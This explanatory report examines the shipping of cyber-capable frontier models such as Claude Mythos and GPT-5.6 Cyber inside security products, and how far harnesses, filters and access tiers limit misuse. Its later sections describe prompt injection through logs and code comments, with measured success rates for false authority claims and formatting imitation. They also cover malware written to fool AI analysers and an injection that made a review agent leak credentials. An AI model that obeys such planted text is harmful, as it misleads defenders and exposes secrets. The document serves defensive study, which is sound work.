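# Shipping frontier AI models only inside security products: does it limit misuse?

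## What does it mean to ship a dangerous model only inside a security product?

In embedded deployment, a company builds an AI model into a product so that customers can use the model's work without interacting with it directly. The product sets the model's task and gives customers a defined output, called the artifact, such as a software patch, an alert or a ranked list of risks. In August 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, adopted this arrangement for Claude Mythos 5, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic had kept it off general sale. The hope is that defenders will benefit from this skill without attackers getting enough access to the model to use it themselves.

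### One skill, two uses

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider do something the owner never intended, such as crashing the machine or taking it over. An exploit is code that uses the mistake, and a patch is a change to the program that removes it. Attackers and defenders both start by finding vulnerabilities, and defenders often write exploits too. They use a small working exploit, called a "proof of concept", to show that a flaw is real before asking a programmer to fix it.

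Dual-use cyber capability is skill that can serve both attackers and defenders. *CyberDualEval* (2026) is a set of 430 test tasks based on existing vulnerabilities, ranging from analysing a flaw to writing a proof of concept to producing a finished exploit. It starts from the observation that a tester and someone preparing an attack can make identical requests for a proof of concept, so a model can't distinguish them by the wording.

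According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, found thousands of serious vulnerabilities in a few weeks, largely without human steering. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was on a line of code that automated tests had hit five million times. Bruce Schneier and David Lie, in Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, add that the model turned flaws in the Firefox browser into 181 usable attacks, compared with two for Anthropic's previous flagship. They criticize Anthropic for not saying how often the model raised false alarms, and note that the security company Aisle reproduced many of the published findings with smaller public models.

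### Weights, APIs, harnesses and the products around them

A trained model consists of its weights, a very large file of numbers. Anyone who has the file can run the model on their own machines and retrain it to drop the refusals its maker built in. Most businesses that use a leading model reach it through an API (application programming interface), a network connection that carries text to and from the model, while the weights stay on servers that the maker or its cloud host controls. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) says this lets the maker track how people use the model, cut them off and enforce its policies. The paper also argues that these controls fail once capable models become widely available, because an open release of weights removes every restriction applied at the server.

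In embedded deployment, most of the limits on the model come from the harness, which is the software around it. The harness writes the model's instructions, gives it files to read, lets it run certain tools and controls how much of its output is passed on.

Three kinds of security product matter here:

- Endpoint detection and response (EDR) runs on each of an organisation's computers, records what programs and users do, spots signs of an attack and can block it.
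- A code scanner reads source code in search of vulnerabilities. Anthropic's own scanner, Claude Security, returns each finding with a category, a confidence rating, a severity rating and a suggested fix.
- Exposure management keeps an inventory of an organisation's machines, accounts and cloud services, works out which weaknesses an attacker could actually reach, and ranks them for repair.

All of them feed the model text that somebody else wrote: source code, file names, commands, log entries.

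### Who can reach the model

Three parties stand in the chain. The lab trains the model. The vendor is the security company whose product runs it. The customer buys the product, and might be a hospital or a bank with no AI staff at all. When the vendor reaches the model through an API, their positions look like this:

| Party | Can write prompts | Sees raw output | Holds the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
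| Lab | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Vendor | Yes, through the harness it builds | Yes | No |
| Customer | No | No, only the artifact | No |

A security product can restrict how customers use the model, but the vendor's engineers still need direct access to write the prompts inside the product. They can send the model any prompt they write and read its replies as they come. Anthropic can see some of what these engineers do because, by default, it retains all traffic to Mythos models for 30 days to look for misuse.

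Anthropic has turned these distinctions into rules. Its *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page for security professionals who want fewer refusals, sorts vendors' offerings by how much access customers have to the model. In a "managed service", the vendor's own staff operate the model and give customers finished work they have reviewed. In a "constrained product", customers use the software themselves but cannot direct the model or see its raw output. Everything else is an "unconstrained product", such as one with a chat box. In October 2026 Anthropic accepted applications only for managed services. By early December it also accepted them for constrained products, provided data retention was on, while unconstrained products remained unavailable. A vendor must be approved to use the model internally before it can apply to build anything for others, so embedded deployment under these rules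 always requires trusted access too.

Sometimes the lab sells the security product itself. A Claude Security customer picks a repository, Mythos scans it, and the customer receives the findings. To work through a fix interactively, the customer uses a separate tool, Claude Code, with whichever models they already had.

### Three other ways to handle the release

A lab can keep a dangerous model to itself and use it to find and report flaws. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) accepts that keeping a model fully closed reduces the risk of misuse, but argues that the benefit to defenders is narrow and depends on one company's private decisions about whom to help.

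Trusted access opens the model to more people. The lab checks people or organisations, and those who pass can write their own prompts and get fewer refusals. OpenAI runs a programme of this kind, and the same paper reports that it has grown to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams.

General release behind filters lets anyone prompt the model and relies on the filters to stop dangerous requests. These are usually classifiers, smaller AI systems that read the exchange and block the model's reply when the subject looks harmful. But a request can look the same whoever sends it, which is the problem *CyberDualEval* starts from, so filtering involves guesswork. Embedded deployment avoids some of that guesswork by fixing the request in advance.

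Anthropic moved through most of these options in under five months. On 7 April 2026 it announced Project Glasswing, which gave Mythos Preview to eleven partner organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and the security vendors CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, and to more than 40 others that maintain critical software. Anthropic did not plan to release the model generally. It wanted defenders to be able to repair the most important software before other people had similar models. On 2 June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries and wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had safeguards strong enough for a general release.

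On 9 June Anthropic launched one underlying model under two names. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public with classifiers that pass cybersecurity requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. It gave the Glasswing partners Claude Mythos 5, which had the cyber safeguards lifted. Anthropic set Fable's classifiers to block ambiguous requests as well as plainly harmful ones, and it counted finding vulnerabilities as ambiguous. Defenders who used Fable to find vulnerabilities therefore got the weaker model for the work where the stronger one would have helped most.

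Problems with the filters emerged within days. On 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it shut the models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) attributes the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the method as essentially asking the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic found that weaker models could do the same things, so the episode is poor evidence that Fable gave attackers anything new, but it is fairly good evidence that filters work poorly when a suspicious request is also the most ordinary defensive one. The government lifted the controls on 30 June,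 and Fable returned the next day.

Embedded deployment began on 21 August, when Anthropic switched Claude Security's scans to Mythos 5 and said it was working with security vendors to build the model into their products. The older routes stayed open. By late November the current version was Mythos 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, vetted organisations could apply to use the model directly, and it also ran inside Claude Security.

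### Where the idea comes from

The reasoning behind the August announcement predates the models. Shevlane (2022) argued in *Structured Access* that a model is both a file that people can copy and a tool that they can use, and that a developer can let people use the tool without giving them the file. He compared this to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building.

Shevlane bases his case on a weakness in the alternative, publishing some information about a model and withholding the rest. He argued that with dual-use technology, partial disclosure can't limit people to good uses, because they either know too little to use the technology at all or enough to use it however they like. His example is DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft released without the last piece of code needed to produce text because its makers worried about offensive replies. Users either could not run it or found substitute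 code online and had the full working model.

Structured access needs two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may use the system, for what purposes, and which capabilities are available to them. Modification and reproduction controls protect the use controls by stopping users from altering the model or building a copy that lacks them. Shevlane thought both sets far easier to maintain when the model stays on the developer's servers.

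He also described a precursor to embedded deployment. A developer building a mathematics helper on GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, could place each user's question inside a fixed template with examples of the model answering mathematics questions and declining one about politics. OpenAI could monitor the prompts and notice if the developer quietly expanded the product's scope. However, users still typed directly into the prompt. A customer of a 2026 security product might do no more than choose a repository, which leaves much less room to influence the model, although the model reads the entire repository.

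Structured access is a way to lend a model out. *Asymmetry by Design*, published in 2025 by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, addressed whom to favour when doing so. It proposed "differential access", in which developers shape access to AI cyber capabilities so that defenders come out ahead of attackers. Its scale runs from actively promoting low-risk capabilities, through managed access, to denying the riskiest ones to all but select defenders, so some defenders should benefit even at the strictest level.

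Both ideas leave the lab to decide who gets access. Shevlane raised this objection himself, and answered that governments or independent bodies could set the terms. Schneier and Lie made the same objection to Glasswing, where a private company was deciding which infrastructure got defended first. They wanted access for specialists in fields such as medical devices and industrial control, whose software the big vendors do not write. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. Embedded deployment eases this problem for customers, since a hospital can benefit through a product it already runs, but vendors still have to ask the lab for access.

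### Anthropic's argument, premise by premise

Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) makes the case for confinement in a few sentences. Laid out in steps, it runs:

1. Misuse comes mostly from people with direct access, who can steer the model toward harmful tasks.
2. A customer who receives only an artifact cannot steer it.
3. So the risk is much lower when customers receive only artifacts.

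The post's example is a repair tool that returns a list of suggested patches and gives its user no way to ask for an exploit. Anthropic gave no measurement for "much lower", so the claim depends on whether its premises are true.

Some kinds of misuse don't require steering the model. A customer might use a scanner as designed, but on a rival's code, which is presumably why Anthropic specifies that Claude Security scans "code you own". An attacker might study a reported flaw or a patch and work back to an n-day exploit, an attack on a flaw that is already public or patched but not yet fixed everywhere. A competitor might collect artifacts in bulk and train another model on them (distillation). If any of these is easy and effective, the claim about where misuse comes from is wrong.

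Prompt injection casts doubt on the claim that customers cannot steer the model. In this attack, someone plants text in the material the model reads, such as a comment in source code, and the model takes it as an instruction. A customer who has no prompt box but supplies the files may be able to steer the model this way, and so may an outsider whose text ends up in a log. Anthropic says that it and its partners have measures to verify that the model stays within its intended scope, so it does not rely only on the missing prompt box.

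The argument also leaves out people who aren't customers, such as the vendor's engineers or an intruder who has stolen the vendor's credentials. Anyone who held the weights, whether a thief or a legitimate vendor or customer, could prompt the model at will without using a product.

Anthropic says the risk is lower than it would be with direct access to the same model. But even if both premises are true, an attacker who can get a similar model elsewhere loses little by being shut out of this one. On 2 June 2026, Anthropic said it expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they could release them without safeguards against misuse.

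## What have vendors shipped, and what can their customers ask of it?

By December 2026, customers could use three security products and services built on the labs' restricted cyber models. Anthropic's Claude Security scans source code. Tenable's Adversary View looks for routes an attacker could take through an organisation's network. CrowdStrike uses OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Cyber in an assessment service. Cisco and IBM had announced products that run Claude Mythos, on 9 November, but had not yet put them on general sale.

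The table starts with the offering that gives customers the least say over what the model does.

| Offering | Model | What the customer supplies | What the customer gets | Who approves actions | What makes a target permissible | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike FAIRR service | GPT-5.6 Cyber | Systems for CrowdStrike to assess | Assessment of risks, attack paths and repair priorities | CrowdStrike's experts oversee the work | CrowdStrike accepts only approved, authorised defensive uses | Available for approved cases |
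| IBM Concert Protect | Claude Mythos | A choice of code repositories | Flaws, a check on whether attackers could use them, proposed edits | The customer's developers | The customer selects the repositories | Announced, with general release planned for early 2027 |
| Tenable One Adversary View | Claude Mythos 5 | A set of machines, confirmed in a chat | Ranked attack paths with evidence and fixes | The customer, through approval rules it sets | The customer already scans the machines with Tenable | On sale since October |
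| Claude Security | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Up to eight repositories, plus written background | Findings that explain the flaw, the attack and the fix | The customer, for every patch | The customer has access to the code and agrees to scan only its own | Public beta for Enterprise customers |
| Cisco AI Defense | Claude Mythos 5 | A live AI application and a test objective in plain language | Report on the attacks, with recommendations | The customer sets the objective and can stop the test | The customer registers the target and is authorised to test it | Announced as "coming soon" for selected enterprises |

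The products are ordered by how much customers can write in their own words and how directly that text shapes the model's task. Tenable and Claude Security are close enough that their order could be reversed. Most public information about these products comes from the companies selling them. The Cisco and IBM announcements contain no performance measurements or customer case studies (EconoTimes, *Cisco and IBM Plan Distinct Cybersecurity Uses for Claude Mythos*, 2026).

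### OpenAI's two routes for security companies

OpenAI's Daybreak Cyber Partner Program offers two routes to companies that want to build on its cyber models. In a product integration, the vendor puts approved capabilities into a limited workflow inside a tool that customers already use, and the customers receive what OpenAI calls "curated outputs". In a managed service, the vendor's trained staff remain "hands-on-keyboard" and the customer receives the result. The two routes closely match Anthropic's categories of constrained product and managed service.

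For misuse, the main difference between a managed service and a product is who handles the customer's request. In a managed service, a trained person can ask why a client wants a system tested, and can refuse. A product can handle far more requests, but it can only apply the checks its designers built in. But a managed service needs more people at the vendor with direct access to the model, and every new client adds to their work.

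A vendor that wants to join registers its interest, discusses its plans with OpenAI, builds and validates its product with help from OpenAI's engineers, and then launches it. OpenAI describes this as a controlled rollout and warns applicants that they may not get into the programme or receive access to a model. Members may not have a product to sell yet. On the programme's page, an executive at Akamai, which delivers and protects web traffic, says only that the company is excited to evaluate how it might use GPT-5.5.

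CrowdStrike (2026) offers something close to the managed-service model. Its Frontier AI Readiness and Resilience (FAIRR) Service runs GPT-5.6 Cyber inside CrowdStrike's own harness to assess a customer's risks, analyse attack paths (the steps an intruder could take to reach something valuable) and help the customer decide what to repair first. CrowdStrike combines the model with its intelligence about attackers and with exploit validation, which tests whether a weakness can be exploited. It plans to extend GPT-5.6 Cyber across Falcon, its main software platform. If Falcon customers then run the analysis themselves, CrowdStrike will lose the protection it has when its staff handle each request.

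Tenable uses OpenAI's models much more narrowly. It hosts the CyberAgents Exchange, a free catalogue of open-source AI agents for security work, and reviews selected listings in three stages. Tenable's software screens the agent, OpenAI's GPT cyber models assess it, and Tenable's researchers check it by hand. An agent that passes gets the tag "Exchange Inspector vetted". The tag tells an attacker almost nothing useful, although the agent's developer wrote the material the model reads.

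### Products that read code and scan data

IBM plans to add Mythos to Concert Protect, its tool for managing vulnerabilities. The plan is to find flaws, check whether attackers could exploit them and prepare fixes (Seyfferth, 2026, *IBM will Claude Mythos in Concert Protect einbauen*). Customers will choose code repositories, and Mythos will search them for unknown flaws, including complex logic errors, according to *Cisco et IBM vont intégrer Mythos à leurs outils de cybersécurité* (Le Monde Informatique, 2026). Concert Protect will add these findings to those from conventional scanners.

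A function called Proof of Exploitability then examines the code, its configuration and the surrounding infrastructure to assess whether an attacker could use the flaw. Le Monde Informatique describes it as an assessment, which would be much less useful to an attacker than the working exploit its name suggests. IBM also plans to supply fixes for open-source components, including fixes adapted to older versions, and to propose code changes that the customer's developers can accept or reject.

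Tenable already sells Adversary View. A customer names a set of machines in a chat with Hexa AI, the assistant in Tenable's platform, and confirms the scope. According to Tenable, the harness then collects the data its scanners have already gathered about those machines: serious vulnerabilities, recent findings, live connections between computers, and small details that no scanning rule would flag. The harness validates this evidence before Mythos analyses it. The customer gets a ranked list of attack paths, with evidence for each and the fix that would block it.

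Suppose a laptop has an open connection to the payroll server and still holds the login of an administrator who once used it. A conventional scanner might report neither fact, because neither is a vulnerability by itself, but together they could let someone who breaks into the laptop reach the payroll system. Adversary View is meant to find combinations like this. It works from stored scan data, so it can find a path between machines without attacking them.

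Tenable runs each Adversary View analysis as a long task inside a Hexa AI chat, where customers can type anything they like. Tenable tells customers that they do not need to work with Mythos directly, but this separation depends on the harness keeping their conversation out of the instructions it gives to Mythos. If the harness failed to do so, Adversary View would count as an unconstrained product under Anthropic's rules. Tenable says it treats its AI agents as untrusted insiders. It uses the harness to limit what they can do, instead of relying on the models to restrict themselves.

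Adversary View can also lead to repairs that nobody approves individually. Customers can pass its recommendations to Hexa AI, which can turn them into automated fixes. In a webinar, Tenable advertises "unattended remediation" alongside approval gates that customers can set themselves. An organisation could therefore require a person to approve every change, or let some changes run on a schedule.

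Tenable had worked with Mythos through Project Glasswing before it built the product. Cisco and IBM were in Glasswing too, so all three outside vendors with a named Mythos product already had direct access to a Mythos model. That access may explain how Tenable could launch in October, when Anthropic was accepting new applications only for managed services.

Claude Security gives customers more ways to tell the model about their software. Anthropic's help page *Use Claude Security* explains that a customer can connect up to eight repositories to a project. Claude reads the code and drafts a threat model, a document that records how the software is deployed, who can reach it and which risks the company accepts. It then runs a deep scan, which can take hours, and later checks new changes to the code.

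Customers can edit the threat model and add their own documents, such as descriptions of the system's architecture. They can also chat with Claude about the project and ask it to update the threat model. The chat runs on one of the models the customer's organisation allows. The Mythos scan reports findings and rates their severity based on the threat model, so what customers write can influence the scan even though they never prompt Mythos.

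Besides the ratings and the suggested fix, each Claude Security finding cites the relevant lines of code and describes how an attacker would reach and exploit the flaw, what conditions the attack needs and what damage it could do, sometimes with a diagram. The patch-only tool in Anthropic's August example doesn't return such a description. A programmer needs the description to judge the problem, but it could also help someone build an exploit.

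In Claude Security, a person must approve every patch before the customer can apply it. Anthropic is less strict about checking who owns the code. For GitHub repositories, an owner of the customer's Claude account installs an app and grants it access. For other hosts, the customer enters an address and a token that can read the repository. Neither step proves that the customer owns the code. The terms forbid scanning other people's code, including open-source projects that are not part of the customer's own codebase, but this protection depends on customers following the terms and on Anthropic catching those who don't. Anthropic does not offer Claude Security with zero data retention, so it can keep data to investigate misuse.

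Companies that require zero data retention can use a Claude Security plugin for Claude Code instead. It uses similar technology but runs on whichever models the customer already has. Anthropic thus gives customers scanning software to use in their own workflows but keeps Mythos inside the hosted service.

### Cisco's product attacks live systems

Cisco's AI Defense is an offensive tool that customers use on their own systems. It does red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone else does. It attacks AI applications, such as customer-service assistants, and agents that can use a company's software and data.

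AI Defense already offers a standard test, which tries thousands of common attacks in minutes, and an adaptive test that responds to what the target does. Cisco is adding Mythos to the adaptive test. Chang and Varakantam (2026), in *Cisco AI Defense to Add Anthropic’s Claude Mythos for AI Red Teaming*, describe how it works:

1. The customer writes the test criteria in plain language.
2. The engine analyses the target and develops attacks to suit the criteria.
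3. It sends the attacks, studies the target's responses, and refines its approach or changes tactics.
4. It evaluates the results, writes a report and recommends what to do next.

Mythos helps plan the attacks and write the messages that carry them out. A bank, for instance, might ask whether its assistant can be tricked into revealing another customer's balance, and the engine would work out how to try. It might begin with a direct request, then pose as a bank employee, then hide the request in a document that the assistant has to summarise.

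Cisco's customers steer the model toward attacks because that is what they pay for. This fits poorly with Anthropic's premise that customers who receive only artifacts cannot steer the model. The protection has to come from limiting which systems customers can attack and recording who attacked them.

Cisco says customers may test only registered targets they have permission to test. It ties each test to a named operator, logs the session and sets a time limit, and the customer can stop the test early. Narcisi (2026), in *Cisco Puts Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Behind AI Defense Red Teaming*, adds that Cisco runs Mythos in a sandbox, an isolated environment where Cisco controls what the model can access and how it starts further agents. Although a sandbox can keep Mythos away from systems outside the test, it cannot establish that the customer had the right to register the target.

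The person running the test may not work for the organisation that owns the target. Cisco executive DJ Sampath told Narcisi that the company's partners, which resell and manage its products, could use Mythos through AI Defense on every client environment that is introducing agents. A partner would need permission from each client. Cisco's *AI Defense OD*, which sets out contract terms for the product, makes the customer responsible for obeying the law and for deciding what to do with the results.

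Customers have no open interface to Mythos, but they may still see some of its output unedited. A customer who operates the target application can record every message it receives, including the attacks that Mythos wrote, and so could read the full text of those attacks even if Cisco's report only summarised them.

The range of targets limits the harm, because a message that fools a company's chatbot will not usually take over a web browser or an operating system. But Cisco also wants to test agents connected to tools and sensitive data, where a successful attack could do more harm than an embarrassing reply. AI Defense has about 400 to 500 customers, according to Narcisi. Cisco plans to start with a selected group and has given no firm date for wider release.

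### Google, Microsoft and Palo Alto Networks

Like Anthropic, Google is both the lab and the vendor. Its closest equivalent to Claude Security is CodeMender, an AI tool that finds and fixes vulnerabilities. CodeMender was still in preview in November, according to *Google puts new limits on AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026). Customers can scan a whole repository, one folder or only the files changed since the last scan.

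CodeMender can also simulate an exploit to confirm that a flaw is real. In November Google let customers run these simulations in a sandbox or on an isolated virtual machine, and added human checks when the tool writes files or runs commands on the customer's computer. Thales, a defence and technology company, said its early evaluation showed the potential to cut the time needed to find vulnerabilities by more than 95%. That figure does not measure how well the limits prevent misuse.

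Microsoft and Palo Alto Networks were Glasswing partners too, but the integrations Anthropic has publicly described for their products use a different model, Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta* lists both companies, along with CrowdStrike, SentinelOne, TrendAI and Wiz, as bringing that model into their security tools. Opus 4.7 was generally available, so customers could also buy access and prompt it directly. These integrations may be useful to defenders, but they are not a way to stop attackers from using a dangerous model.

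### Has a restricted model entered endpoint detection?

None of the five offerings in the table uses its restricted model in the EDR loop of detecting and blocking attacks. Claude Security and Concert Protect read code, Adversary View analyses data from earlier scans, CrowdStrike's FAIRR service assesses risks, and AI Defense runs tests on demand.

CrowdStrike's announcement also covers Falcon Guardian, a product that monitors AI agents as they run, including OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and can stop unauthorised behaviour. CrowdStrike presents this product separately from its use of GPT-5.6 Cyber and does not say that the model decides what to block.

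Anthropic says its partners have built products on Claude Opus that help security teams sort through alerts and identify threats. Google describes a more automatic system for cloud workloads, in which AI models trigger investigations, reconstruct what programs did and isolate threats in real time. Neither company says these products use a cyber model that it withholds from general release.

Speed and cost probably help to explain why the restricted models have started elsewhere. EDR may have only moments to stop a malicious program, while a first Claude Security scan can take several minutes or hours. Anthropic charges at least $8 for Mythos 5.2 to read a million tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. If an organisation's computers recorded a million events a day, at 500 tokens each, having Mythos read them once would cost at least $4,000 a day. It would be cheaper to have ordinary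 detection software filter the events first and send only the suspicious ones to the model. CrowdStrike's plan to bring GPT-5.6 Cyber to the rest of Falcon could lead to such an arrangement.

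## Can anyone steer the model beyond the product's task?

A customer might try to get an exploit out of a product designed to produce patches. An outsider with no account might plant text in a file or log that the product will read. Vendors restrict access to the model in several ways, but some of these restrictions don't block text that arrives inside the data.

### What stands between a person and the model

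Suppose a customer of a code scanner wants the model to write an exploit for a web server that thousands of other companies run. In a fully restricted product, the attempt has to get past six layers:

1. The vendor writes the model's instructions in advance. The customer presses a button to start a scan and has nowhere to type a different request. This stops people from simply asking.
2. The harness restricts what the customer can supply, for example to a choice from a list of connected repositories. This stops requests typed into other fields, and it can keep the model away from systems that the customer has not registered.
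3. The harness limits the model's tools. A model that can only read files cannot attack a server or send data elsewhere, even if someone has persuaded it to try.
4. The harness returns only a fixed kind of output. If the model writes an exploit anyway, the harness discards it because it is not a patch, a rating or a line number.
5. Filters check what goes in and what comes out. They look for text that fits the format but does not belong there, such as exploit code in a field meant for an explanation.
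6. The vendor and the lab keep logs. Logging will not block a first attempt, but it helps them notice a customer who keeps testing the limits, and close the account.

The first layer works only if the model follows its instructions. Ordinary code can enforce the limits on inputs, tools and output format, so they hold even when the model misbehaves. Filters fall in between, because they are often AI models too and make mistakes.

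Filtering is easier in a narrow product than in a chatbot, where it requires guessing the user's purpose. Patching software doesn't require sending anyone an exploit, so a patching tool's filter can block any output that contains one.

Few products have all six layers at full strength. Cisco's customers describe the attacks they want in plain language, which weakens the first two layers. Claude Security returns written explanations as well as ratings, so its output is harder to police than a list of line numbers.

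### Why the layers matter more when the model refuses less

A general-purpose model's training also protects against misuse, because it teaches the model to refuse most requests for malware. But the same training makes it refuse some legitimate security work, so OpenAI trained its specialised cyber models to refuse less.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives figures for the difference. OpenAI tested how often each of its models completed requests for advanced cyber work, such as combining several flaws into one exploit, bypassing a login or gaining administrator privileges.

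| Model | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, the general-purpose model | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders access to Sol without OpenAI's usual external filters. Removing those filters raised the completion rate by only half a percentage point, so nearly all the blocking on these requests came from Sol's training. OpenAI reduced that protection in GPT-5.6-Cyber.

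The test measures whether a model will answer, not whether its exploit works. OpenAI's other tests suggest that the two GPT-5.6 models are much closer in skill than in willingness to answer. GPT-5.6-Cyber was better at turning known flaws into exploits, and at finding new vulnerabilities and judging their severity. Sol scored higher on another test of finding and reporting vulnerabilities, which OpenAI attributes to GPT-5.6-Cyber sometimes writing shorter reports. Sol also did best on a harder exploit test that limited each model to 300 turns.

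Suppose a harness blocks 99% of attempts to send the model a forbidden request. If the models answered the remaining 1% at the rates in OpenAI's test, Sol would answer one or two out of 10,000 attempts and GPT-5.6-Cyber would answer 95. A vendor that switched from Sol to GPT-5.6-Cyber would need a harness that let through about 1/63 as many attempts to keep the same protection.

These figures are weak evidence about Anthropic's models, because Mythos 5 is Fable 5 without the cyber classifiers. A vendor that embeds Mythos therefore has to replace the protection those classifiers provided from outside the model.

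OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risk, both from people who misuse them and from the models' own misbehaviour. It advises customers with direct access to run the models in isolated environments, away from the open internet and sensitive live systems, and to specify which systems the models may access. It also recommends an automatic reviewer that checks actions needing special permission before they happen. An embedded product would build in these restrictions, among others, but customers with direct access have to set them up themselves.

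### Outsiders can write to the model too

Prompt injection works because a language model receives its instructions and data as text, with no firm barrier between them. The attacker never needs to see the product's interface.

Security products are especially exposed because they have to read what attackers write. When someone tries to break into a website, the website records the username they chose for each failed login. Attackers also write the phishing emails that security products examine. In code review, an outsider may have written the title, description and comments of a proposed change, and Microsoft (2026) describes tools that put this text into the model's prompt.

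Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, measured how well prompt injection works through logs. They generated 200 artificial log entries for each of three tasks, 120 of them recording attacks, and planted text in the malicious ones. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, then had to label each entry, summarise it or recommend a response. An injection counted as successful if the model called the attack harmless, played it down or left it out, or advised the defender to do nothing.

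The researchers tried four styles of planted text against four set-ups, for 48 combinations in all. The table gives the average success rate across the four styles.

| Defence | Labelling | Summarising | Recommending a response | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 38% | 21% | 27% |
| Data in marked fields, with a warning that it is untrusted | 8% | 31% | 13% | 17% |
| Marked fields, plus removal of suspicious phrases | 11% | 19% | 9% | 13% |
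| Marked fields, plus a fixed set of permitted answers | 12% | 16% | 8% | 12% |

How well the planted text worked depended heavily on its style. Blunt orders to ignore earlier instructions never worked in the labelling task, but false claims of authority got the undefended model to label 68% of attacks as harmless. Text that imitated the system's own formatting corrupted 96% of the undefended model's summaries.

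The last row is the closest to embedded deployment, because the model could return only permitted answers. Planted text could still push it toward the wrong one. False claims of authority succeeded in 33% of labelling cases, and imitation succeeded in 38% of summaries. A fixed format can therefore stop a security product from handing out exploits, but planted text can still make it miss an attack.

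These rates probably overstate the danger for a current frontier model. They may also overstate how easily someone could hide a whole intrusion, which usually leaves more than one trace. If an intrusion left ten log entries and each had a 68% chance of fooling the model, all ten would fool it about 2% of the time. This assumes the chances are independent, but text that fools the model in one entry is likely to fool it in the next, so the true figure is probably higher. An attacker who instead wants the model to run a harmful command needs to succeed only once.

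### Malware written for AI readers

Attackers have already tried to steer AI models outside the laboratory. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes a malware sample that someone uploaded to the scanning site VirusTotal in June 2025. The sample contained text meant to make any AI model reading it ignore its instructions and report that it had found no malware. Check Point tested the sample on OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, and neither model did so. The malware looked unfinished, so it may have been an experiment.

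A year later the attempts were more elaborate. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* describes a program that steals passwords and browser data from Macs. SentinelLABS links the program to North Korea with high confidence. It carries 38 fake system messages about crashes, full disks and expired sessions. The messages imitate the formatting of an AI analysis tool, apparently to make the model stop its analysis as if its session were failing.

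Another malware author tried to make an AI model refuse to analyze the code. *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier on Security, 2026) describes spyware that began with a long comment containing fake instructions and text about nuclear and biological weapons, which had no effect on how the program ran. A scanner that passed the start of the file to a model might get a refusal before the model reached the malicious part. A model trained to refuse fewer cyber requests could still refuse, because its maker has good reason to keep the refusals about weapons.

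Neither account gives a success rate, so these cases are much stronger evidence that attackers expect AI to read their work than that attackers can fool it. The harness could defeat both tricks by treating an abandoned analysis as a warning and sending the file to a person.

Evron (2026), in *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet*, examined twelve open-source code scanners, two of which he helps maintain. Three of the twelve required the model's reply to follow an exact format and treated anything else, including a reply that broke off early, as "no vulnerability". An attacker could therefore hide a vulnerability from those scanners by making the model fail, without having to persuade it that the code was safe.

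### What the defences achieve

The simplest defence is to mark outside text as data and tell the model not to follow instructions in it. In Pandey and Bhujang's test, this cut the attacks' average success rate from 27% to 17%. It did little against text that imitated the system's formatting, which still corrupted 75% of summaries.

One scanner in Evron's study, raptor, uses a stronger version that wraps outside text in markers containing a one-time code, so an attacker cannot know in advance how to fake the end of the passage. It also reopens a finding if planted text seems to have led the model to dismiss it. OpenAI's Codex Security instructs every model that works on a scan to treat repository text as data, but this protection depends on the models following the instruction.

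Removing suspicious text before the model sees it can work better than telling the model to distrust it. *ALIBI* (Wu and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) found that telling older or smaller models to distrust code comments barely helped on three of four vulnerability detectors, while removing comments that could not be verified against the code cut attack success below 3% on all four.

But a security product can't remove everything that looks hostile, because hostile text is often the evidence it needs. *SecureCAI* (2026), a study of AI assistants for security teams, found that filtering inputs reduced accuracy on ordinary security work by an average of 15%. The filters threw out legitimate material that resembled an attack.

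The same study had more success with training. Its base model followed injected instructions 80.4% of the time. Constitutional AI, a general method that trains a model to follow written principles, cut this to 40.4%, and a version adapted to security work cut it to 4.3%. Even 4.3% is a concern when outsiders can send the product as much text as they like.

Some injections will get through, and how much damage they can do depends largely on which tools the model has. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* describes an attack that Aonan Guan and two other researchers disclosed in April 2026. One target was Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, which checks proposed code changes and is separate from Claude Security. Planted text made its AI agent run commands, collect login credentials and publish them as a security finding.

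The output had the right format, but that did not help because the agent could run commands on a machine that held secrets and put those secrets in the finding. Anthropic rated the problem critical and removed one of the agent's tools. Guan argued that Anthropic should have given the agent only the tools that a review needs.

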